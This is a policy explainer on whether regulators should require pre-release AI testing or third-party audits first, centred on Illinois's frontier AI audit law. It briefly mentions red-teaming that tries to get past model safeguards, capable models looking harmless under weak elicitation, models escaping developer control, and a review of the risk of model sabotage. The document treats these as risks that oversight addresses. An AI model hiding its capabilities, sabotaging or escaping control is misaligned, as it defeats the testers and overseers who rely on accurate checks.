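# Testing AI Before Release or Auditing It: Which Should Regulators Require First?

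## What pre-release tests and algorithm audits are

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves whether their products are safe and fair enough to sell. Governments that want someone else to check have two main tools, pre-deployment tests and third-party audits. A pre-deployment test evaluates a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the company releases it. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a system or a company meets a stated criterion and issues a written finding. Here, "model" means the trained program, and "system" means the product that a company builds around it, with its settings and its users.

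Medicine is a common comparison. Drug makers run clinical trials within a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration sets, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticizes the lack of an equivalent for AI. Lawmakers who agree still have to specify what they want done, and the available terms are ambiguous.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, found that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to draw out bad outputs, but organisers do it for different reasons. Some want to discover harms that nobody foresaw, so they need a broad mix of testers who are free to try anything. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard works, and they do better with specialists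 who follow a fixed protocol. A law that required only "red-teaming" would let companies choose which kind to do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more neatly between evaluation, verification and audit. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. On these definitions, a pre-deployment test is an evaluation that happens before release. Auditors may also run evaluations, but they always need a claim or standard to audit against.

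### How a test differs from an audit

| | Pre-deployment test | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before release | Usually after release, often every year |
| What it covers | A model and its safeguards | A system in use, or a whole company |
| Who does it | The developer's staff, a contractor or a government body | An outside body |
| Yardstick | A score or a danger threshold, often one the developer chose | A law, a metric or a published policy |

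The results of both pre-release tests and audits soon go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so within a few months a pre-release test may describe a product that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks for the same reason. Auditors can repeat their checks after the model is released, when pre-deployment testing has ended.

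The difference in what each tool covers matters more. A tester with access to a model can learn a good deal about how it responds to prompts, but nothing about whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers or whether engineers are already using a riskier model inside the company. That is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation. Bogen worries that measurements of a model on its own often have only a tenuous connection with the harm that follows once people use it in a product.

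Researchers commonly distinguish three parties that may assess an AI system. A company that assesses itself is the first party, a reviewer under contract to the company is a second party, and a more independent reviewer is a third party. Under these definitions, an auditor paid by the company it audits is a second party. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party" more loosely, for any outsider who assesses, evaluates, audits or verifies, and most discussion of the subject does the same.

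Outside audits vary widely in how independent they are. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software, both of which examined a company's claims about bias. The vendor HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, put the report behind a legal agreement, and published nothing on how far it had influenced the wording. Academics who audited the vendor pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. They took the money as a university research grant before delivering any results, and their contract barred the company from editing the findings. Other scholars still accused them of a conflict of interest. Government testers can also lack full independence. Bogen rated the independence of the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "moderate" because the parties had kept the terms private.

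Bogen sorts checks into four types, from broadest to narrowest. Exploratory checks search for harms without a preset list. Structured checks work through a prepared list of harms, such as a catalogue of human rights. Focused checks study one harm or one required procedure in depth. Specific checks compare one measurement with one benchmark. Narrower checks produce results that outsiders can compare and regulators can act on, but they miss anything outside their scope, which may be most of what matters when a technology is new.

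### One company, five checks

Larkfield, an invented company, sells a hiring tool that scores job applications for employers. It has also trained a large general-purpose model that can write code and answer questions about biology.

The large model makes Larkfield a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, defines these models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and classes a frontier developer as "large" if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. Suppose Larkfield meets both criteria. It will then have a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the Illinois text), a published document that lists the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it acts. In its framework,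 Larkfield names biological weapons as one such risk and promises extra safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone make them.

In a pre-deployment test, testers find out before release whether the model has crossed that threshold. They write questions about the laboratory steps that experts regard as the real obstacles to making a weapon, and score the model's answers. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make with prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. If they make too little effort, a capable model can look harmless. If the model crosses the threshold, Larkfield adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse such requests, and testers try to get past them. Executives then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkfield's own staff may do all of this testing, or the company may bring in a specialist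 firm or a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

Nobody in that sequence has looked at the hiring tool.

**The bias audit.** A bias audit compares an algorithm's outcomes across groups such as sexes or races. Larkfield's auditor collects a year of records. The tool scored 1,000 men and passed 300 of them on to an interview, a selection rate of 30%. It scored 800 women and passed on 180, a rate of 22.5%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group:

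impact ratio = 22.5% ÷ 30% = 0.75

New York City's hiring law uses this measure. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign, though a court case would generally call for tests of statistical significance as well. The auditor can calculate the ratio without examining the software, but it doesn't show why the gap exists or whether the tool picks good workers.

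In a **compliance audit**, an auditor checks whether a company did what a law or its own published policy says it must do. In its framework, Larkfield promises to run a biological test before every major update and to have a named executive sign each release. The auditor reads test logs and minutes, interviews staff, and finds that engineers shipped the March update without repeating the test. The auditor reports this as a departure from the framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* uses the term "compliance audits" for the yearly checks that Illinois will require of large frontier developers. A company that promised very little in its own policy could pass an audit against that policy if it kept those few promises.

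An **adequacy review** would catch such a company, because it judges whether Larkfield's framework is any good rather than whether Larkfield followed it. Reviewers ask whether the threshold would trip before the model became dangerous, and whether one executive's signature is enough if that executive's bonus depends on the launch date. They cannot answer from Larkfield's own documents, because those documents are what they are judging. They need an outside standard, which may be a regulation, the practice of better companies or their own expertise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a developer's claims and to evaluate its practices against regulations and the industry's best practice. Compliance audits and adequacy reviews are easy to confuse in law, and a statute that provides only for the compliance audit may leave the public believing that it provides for both.

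If Larkfield sells the hiring tool in the European Union, it must complete a **conformity assessment**, which combines features of the tests and audits in the table above. The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, and the provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the legal requirements before putting it on the market. The assessment is therefore timed like a test, but its content is closer to that of a compliance audit. It covers whether Larkfield manages risk and data properly, provides for human oversight, and has kept sufficient technical records.

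### Where the tools overlap

In the March episode, an auditor was checking whether a test had taken place. Outsiders also do testing work that looks very much like auditing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's members, all of them developers, gives three reasons for bringing outsiders in. A developer may lack the expertise or staff to do the work alone, want a second opinion from people who use their own methods, or want confirmation of work it has already done.

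The line between testing and auditing is less clear when an outsider checks a developer's results. The outsider may re-run the developer's tests, which is most useful when a model scored just below a danger threshold. The outsider may also review the method without running any tests, for example by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A third approach is to look for gaps in the whole argument from test results to release decision. The Frontier Model Forum calls all three "assessment" and explicitly excludes broader auditing from its account, but an auditor would recognise most of this work.

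Pre-release tests and algorithm audits usually differ in what happens after the results come in. An outside tester may give the results to the developer and have no further role. Bogen reports that METR, a research organisation that has helped leading companies evaluate their models, has cautioned against treating this work as meaningful oversight. A requirement for "independent testing" in a bill means little unless the bill also specifies who chooses the tests, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result.

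### Why both depend on standards

A standard is an agreed, written specification of what to measure or do, how to do it, and what counts as passing. The impact ratio comes close to being one, since two auditors with Larkfield's records will both arrive at 0.75. But teams that test Larkfield's model for help with biological weapons may get different results, because they may write different questions, put different effort into elicitation and disagree about what "substantial help" means. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors difficult to compare.

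Somebody could write a standard for that test now, but judging whether it would be worth following requires evaluation science, the research into whether AI tests measure what they claim to, give repeatable results and predict behaviour in use. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

Audits have the same problem, even in fields with a long legal history. Bogen recounts how an independent monitor and the lending company Upstart tried to establish whether Upstart could use a model that was equally accurate but less harmful to minority borrowers. They reached an impasse because they could not agree on how to treat statistical uncertainty. She has a similar doubt about the EU's Digital Services Act. Auditors give very large online platforms a yearly verdict of "positive", "positive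 with comments" or "negative", but the law is not concrete about how a platform should deal with a given risk, so auditors have little to judge the platform against. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, accept the point and call for meaningful standards to audit against.

The accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with checks of very different rigour. (Desai runs an audit firm that sells this service and would gain from stricter rules on who can offer it.) One attempt to fill this gap is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence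 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

### What to require first

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists American proposals for audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside the companies. A legislature could require all of them, but the order matters because few organisations can yet do this work well, and whatever the law requires first will take up most of their time.

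Supporters of immediate audits want outsiders to start checking companies against existing laws and promises, and they expect standards to improve through use. The standards-first camp replies that a required check is only as good as the measurement it relies on, and wants governments to pay for better measurement before requiring checks. Supporters of government testing want a public body to examine the most capable models before release, because some harms could not be undone. A fourth group wants governments to license private assessors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and phase in requirements as the profession grows. California took a first step in this direction in September 2026 with laws that set standards for such organizations and create a registry of evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson,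 2026).

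## The case for requiring third-party audits now

Supporters of immediate audits first point out that a frontier developer runs its own safety tests, decides whether the results are good enough, and writes the public account of both. AI companies "grade their own homework", as Scott Wisor put it in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the Illinois law.

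Brundage and colleagues explain why this goes wrong even at a well-meaning company. Its staff may lack the expertise to foresee every way a system could hurt people outside the company, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. The company also wants to ship its product, so managers facing a deadline can press a safety team to narrow a test or sign off early, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX. American aviation regulators had handed much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who were under commercial pressure. A flawed control system passed certification, and two crashes killed 346 people.

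Regulators could make companies publish more, and California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The law firm Akerman describes the result as "buyer beware", because the public has to judge the documents for itself. Brundage and colleagues doubt that it can. Published reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies also could not safely publish everything, because full details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or of how a company protects its model from theft, would help people trying to build the weapon or steal the model. An auditor can examine such material in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

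Voluntary checking has not been enough. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, only a few developers took part, usually under confidential, one-off contracts. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and those with more depended on the company's goodwill. A voluntary system also leaves careful developers with costs that careless ones avoid. Customers could in principle insist on audits, but some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, hardly sell to customers.

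A legal duty might ease the shortage of trained auditors by giving audit firms a reason to hire. Few firms will train people to audit frontier developers while nobody is buying audits, so developers can fairly say that there is nobody to buy from. With a statutory start date, both sides know when the work will begin. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) makes this argument for Illinois and predicts that the state's law will be a "catalyst" for expertise, standards and methods nationwide.

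Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They describe a legal mandate as a hedge in case market pressure proves too weak, and warn that it could burden companies without making anyone safer. They formally recommend only that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. They also warn that auditors will be tempted to cut corners if asked for more audits than they can deliver. A mandate could therefore create a bad auditing profession as easily as a good one, and the catalyst argument is a prediction that it will create a good one.

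The last argument is that people may be harmed while regulators wait. Brundage and colleagues point out that many industries got rigorous outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state senate, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the House, argued that the harms had already begun. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that he cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Neither clearly falls under his law, which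 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

The case against delay is simpler for hiring software. Employers already use it to reject applicants and are already subject to discrimination law. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio from existing records, so civil-rights advocates who want bias audits can ask for them now instead of waiting for a new method.

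### What the Illinois law requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the audit mandate as the foundation of the whole Act, and compares the auditor's job with that of the accounting firms that check large companies' books. (The coalition is an advocacy group, and its staff advised on the bill's wording.)

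The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, such as the hypothetical Larkfield. The computing threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and the revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue. The duty also covers only a few risks. A model must both have caused harm on the scale above and have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The duty covers Larkfield's large model but not bias in its hiring tool.

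From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company will apply at those thresholds, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The General Assembly did not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

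Law firms have described the scope of the audit required by Illinois's AI safety law differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions the Act's "transparency, safety and reporting obligations" and then an annual audit of compliance, as if the audit covered them all. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to audits of frontier models, which suggests that auditors will test the models themselves. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering only the law's section on safety frameworks.

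DLA Piper is right. Section 10(d) requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law. They did so a few lines later, where they gave the auditor unredacted copies of everything published under the Act. But Section 10 covers more than its title, "Frontier AI framework", suggests.

| Duty in the Illinois Act | Does the audit cover it? |
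|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay the state's fees | No |
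| Protect whistleblowers | No |

The broad reading has some support in Section 17, which lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law if the state has designated one. That law would have to require audits of risk assessment and "critical safety incident reporting" at least as strict as those in Illinois, so a drafter may have thought that the Illinois audit covered incident reports. But Section 17 only sets conditions for recognising a federal law, and it would be odd to read it as adding to the duty in Section 10. Even on the narrow reading, an auditor can check whether Larkfield followed its own procedure for responding to incidents, because a framework must describe one. The auditor can't check whether Larkfield met the state's 72-hour deadline unless the framework also commits the company to meeting it.

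The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such people could qualify. The state does not license auditors or keep a list of approved firms. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not tie the fee to the result.

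The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect its secrets, it may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself, both of which Brundage and colleagues consider important. An auditor could argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary, but a reluctant developer could dispute this.

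In the audit report, the auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements. The report would cover Larkfield's missed biological test in March if the auditor judged it material. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power to do the job. It lists the audit staff and any conflicts of interest and describes the methods, and the lead auditor signs it.

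Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer, not the auditor, decides what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted copy, and the Act gives them no express right to the full one. This is a serious weakness because the case for auditing rests on facts that companies cannot publish, and the state might struggle to notice if a developer cut too much.

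Under the Act, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but it could help the attorney general find one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the higher fine would be 0.6% of that revenue, and it would have little effect on the most successful developers. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and it sets no penalty for careless auditors.

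Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time left to build audit expertise at roughly a year and a half from signing.

### How New York lost its audit clause

New York was almost the first to require third-party audits. The state's legislature approved a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that required third-party audits of compliance, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then had to decide whether to sign it. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that New York governors can delay that decision until the end of the year, and that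 Hochul often uses the time to negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes she and legislative leaders agree on before she signs.

Hochul wanted something close to California's law, which has no audit duty. A person familiar with the talks said in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* that the bill had also lost its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm. She signed the Act in December 2025. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights blames the loss of the audit clause on months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) mentions millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology firms. Neither source identifies who asked for the clause's removal. The simplest explanation is that the clause was dropped when Hochul, partly because of lobbying, moved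 the bill closer to California's law.

Dougherty reports that New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois duty in New York law, and Schwab found no mandatory independent assessment of any kind. Schwab reads the final Act as requiring developers only to describe how they use third parties, so a developer could comply by hiring a consultant who does a superficial review.

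### Who backed the Illinois bill, and who opposed it

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate. Dougherty reports that the large developers would have preferred a federal law to differing state laws. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. OpenAI's stated reason was therefore consistency between states, which has little to do with the merits of auditing. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, but Dougherty gives no reason for its support.

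Both companies may also have had a commercial motive. A company that already pays for some outside review loses less from a mandate than a rival that pays for none, and both had voluntarily brought in outsiders. METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and third parties had reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models. The bill was also fairly mild. Its fines were small, and auditors would check each company against a framework the company had written itself.

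The trade groups focused on the audit clause. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that the bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier safety when none existed, and included no way to create them or to certify auditors. Companies, it argued, would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a fine. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the clause, or at least to commission a study and delay audits until the foundations were in place. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

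Parts of NetChoice's testimony do not apply to the law as passed. NetChoice objected to a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and to child-safety provisions, but the final law includes neither. It also warned about the burden on startups, but the law does not require audits of startups with less than $500 million in revenue. Its complaint about the lack of auditors is harder to dismiss, and some people with no obvious stake in the bill share it. In a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

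Wisor expects developers to turn to the Big Four accounting firms, or perhaps to members of the AI Evaluator Forum such as METR, Transluce and AVERI. The accountants know how to audit and would have to hire people who understand AI, while the research groups have the opposite problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams, and extra training for academics who already have the technical skills. (Brundage works at AVERI, and several co-authors work at METR and Transluce, so their employers could benefit from a larger market for audits.)

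The shortage matters more for some audit tasks than for others. Finding out whether Larkfield skipped its biological test in March is ordinary audit work, and eighteen months seems long enough to prepare for it. Judging whether the company assessed its danger thresholds properly is much more technical, and two competent auditors might well disagree, so TechNet's objection is strongest for that task. The NYU centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency could help by issuing non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, though the Act does not require it to.

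### Auditing a company against its own promises

The main objection, from people who want more oversight, is that Illinois will measure each developer against a document that the developer wrote. Even Wisor, who supports the law, concedes that a company could pass its audit and still release something dangerous.

Schwab thinks that such a system also gives companies a reason to promise less. If breaking a promise is a violation, the legally safest framework is one that is hard to break. Larkfield could replace "we will run a biological test before every major update" with "we will run such tests as appropriate". Its auditor would then have little basis for finding a violation in March. Real frameworks already contain similar language. The NYU centre quotes the line "we may also solicit external expert input" from one of them, and points out that no auditor could meaningfully check that commitment.

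Developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks even without audits, since New York also makes it a violation for them to break their own frameworks. Audits strengthen that incentive by making violations more likely to be discovered.

The Illinois Act offers some protection against this. Larkfield could not leave out thresholds or security altogether, because the framework has to address all ten subjects. If it materially changed its promise about biological tests, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and customers, journalists and legislators could compare the new version with the old one. It could not make materially false claims about how well it manages catastrophic risk. The auditor's assessment of internal controls might also reveal that nobody in the company had the authority to stop a launch, even if the framework never promised that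 someone would. A company could still write a weak framework at the outset, when there is no earlier version to compare it with.

The NYU centre's main reply is that a more ambitious audit would not yet work. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, whereas an auditor can establish whether a company did what it said. That is a good reason to start with compliance audits, but nobody should infer from a clean report that a model is safe.

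Schwab would also require adequacy reviews. She accepts that no authoritative standard for them exists, but wants legislators to impose the duty before regulators write minimum criteria, because otherwise the criteria may never be written. The NYU centre wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. Until such standards exist, auditors judging adequacy would rely largely on personal opinion. TechNet feared the same problem with the much narrower audit that Illinois chose.

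## The case for building standards and evaluation science first

Auditors need criteria to judge AI systems against, and for many of the most serious AI risks nobody has agreed on any. Supporters of building standards first therefore argue that governments should fund the development of these criteria before they require audits. Otherwise, they say, auditors will produce checks that look rigorous but establish very little.

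An auditor with a deadline and no agreed criterion is likely to choose whatever is easiest to measure, which may not be what matters. Suppose Larkfield replaced its hiring tool with a lottery. Over thousands of applications, men and women would pass at almost the same rate, so the impact ratio would be close to 1, a nearly perfect score. Employers would be paying for random numbers, but an auditor who had to report only the impact ratio would find nothing wrong.

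If auditors each choose their own measure, their results also can't be compared. One might test whether Larkfield's large model can explain how a pathogen spreads, while another tests whether a rival's model can fix failed laboratory procedures. If both models passed, a hospital choosing between them could not tell which was safer.

A pass from a weak audit might even be worse than no audit. A hospital that knows nobody has checked a model may test it or keep it away from patients, but it may do neither if it sees an auditor's signature. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a related warning about certifying auditors' methods. Best practice is still emerging, so a certificate could suggest that experts agree when they do not. Certification is also static, which makes it harder for audit firms to change their methods as practice improves. A poor first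 measure could then last for years. These are predictions about how buyers and audit firms would behave, and the government gave no example from AI.

Two groups make this case for different reasons. Researchers who study evaluation want better measurements before regulators base rules on them. Technology companies and their trade bodies also complain about missing standards, but many of them want fewer legal duties whatever the standards are. A legislator can tell the groups apart by asking which legal duties each would accept once the standards existed.

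### What a science of evaluation would need

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) set out the research case in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and three American universities, so the argument comes from inside the industry as well as outside it. They write that no valid and reliable evaluation exists yet for many questions about how AI performs in real use. They include red-teaming and case-by-case audits among the methods that "fall woefully short" of systematic assessment. In their account, a mature science has theories that researchers can test, instruments that give consistent results and keep being improved, and findings that hold outside the laboratory.

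Test results may not be **repeatable**, because generative models are partly random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the law required Larkfield's model to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests, and testers sent it 200. The model might refuse 183 (91.5%) on Monday and pass, then refuse 177 (88.5%) on Tuesday and fail. With only 200 requests, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. A standard would have to specify the number of requests, the model's settings, and how to treat results close to 90%.

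**Validity** means that a test measures what its users think it measures. Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems*, adapt a method from political science, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas. The method has three steps: define a broad concept explicitly, write a procedure for scoring examples against that definition, and apply the procedure to actual cases. Chouldechova et al. want evaluators to do the same for the context of use and the metric.

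Larkfield's promise about models that give "substantial help" with biological weapons shows how much work the first step involves. Testers have to decide whether the help is for a trained biologist or a beginner, which stages of the work count, and whether to compare the model with a search engine or with no help at all. They also have to choose a metric, because an average score would hide a model that usually does badly but produces a usable protocol in one attempt out of fifty.

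Because defining "substantial help" involves judgement as well as engineering, Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem for social science. They hope this approach will bring people with other expertise into the debate over what the concepts should mean. The work is slow, and Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues call the first step "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive" in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026). They have built AI tools to help people do it. Researchers were therefore still looking for an efficient way to define what they want to measure in May 2026, two months before Illinois enacted its audit duty.

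**Predicting real use** is the hardest requirement. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review of evaluations published up to December 2023, which found that fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered wider context. They use misinformation as an example. Testers can check whether a model's statements are true by reading its output, and an accuracy score measures only this. They need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes the false statements, and studies of whole platforms to learn how those statements spread.

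Drug regulators deal with the same problem by collecting reports after a product goes on sale. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to an American vaccine database revealed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Similarly, an AI developer might learn from users that its model writes working code that people misunderstand and misapply. Testers could then also check whether the code is easy to read, and the next pre-release test would predict real use a little better.

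Researchers can only learn whether a test predicts harm by comparing its results with what happens after release, which weakens the case for finishing the science before imposing any duties. Companies hold most of that information, and some will probably not share it unless a law requires them to. The history of car safety that Weidinger and colleagues recount also fits poorly with a strict sequence of science first and duties second. The United States passed its main vehicle safety law in 1966, and they cite the campaigner Ralph Nader, who credited much of the later fall in deaths to enforcement of mandatory standards. European regulators later widened their idea of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists, so a narrow first measure need not be permanent.

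Weidinger and colleagues ask for investment in measurement, shared tools and institutions, but they don't ask legislators to postpone audits. They give strong evidence that the money is needed. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, on 30 models required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. By contrast, researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours.

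### Britain's decision to wait on certifying auditors

The UK government acted on a version of the standards-first position in September 2025. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted to raise the quality of "AI assurance", its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Buyers had no good way to tell competent firms from poor ones. Certificates for practitioners existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The department also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

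It considered three remedies:

| Option | Who or what would get the certificate | The government's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual auditors and other practitioners | Most promising in the near term, but a regulated professional body may be premature |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Market not mature enough |
| Accreditation | A firm | Market not mature enough |

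The state of technical standards was a large part of the reason. Some standards already existed for bias audits, performance testing and risk assessment, but many were new and few firms had adopted them. The UK government was therefore claiming less than NetChoice, which said in Illinois that no generally accepted auditing standards existed. Cost and the variety of assurance methods also counted against certifying processes. Certifying the security of computer products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and the expense kept many firms out. AI assurance firms tailor their work to each client, which makes it hard to certify a fixed method.

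The department chose to start with practitioners. It promised to convene a consortium of professional and standards bodies, which would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills practitioners need, and a survey of the information they need from clients. The consortium could then work towards a certification or registration scheme, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The government set no date for the scheme.

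The government committed £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of finding and managing the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round of applications planned for spring 2026. That is about 1% of the £1.01 billion that the government estimated the assurance industry added to the economy in 2024. The government gave no figure for the consortium's budget.

The roadmap is a plan for growing an industry and does not oblige any company to buy an audit. Its reasoning about certification still matters in Illinois, which has no licensing scheme for auditors and where regulators may be tempted to create one quickly. But a government could agree with all of it and still require simple audits in the meantime.

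### Companies that called mandatory audits premature

The same dispute had already arisen when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on how to make AI developers accountable. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises the arguments over compulsory checks. TechNet, which later opposed the Illinois audit clause, told the agency that its members thought it "premature" to mandate independent audits. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits an immature way to detect bias.

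Other commenters had objections that went beyond the lack of standards. HRPA, writing about employment, argued that no mature and accepted standards existed for judging whether AI is biased. It added that audits might be too burdensome, deepen mistrust of the technology and infringe intellectual property rights. Better standards would address the first objection but do little about the others. The Developers Alliance wanted accountability to be voluntary, with companies assessing their own risks. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also preferred self-assessment. Even perfect standards would not change these positions, so a legislator who funded the standards should not expect these groups to support a mandate afterwards.

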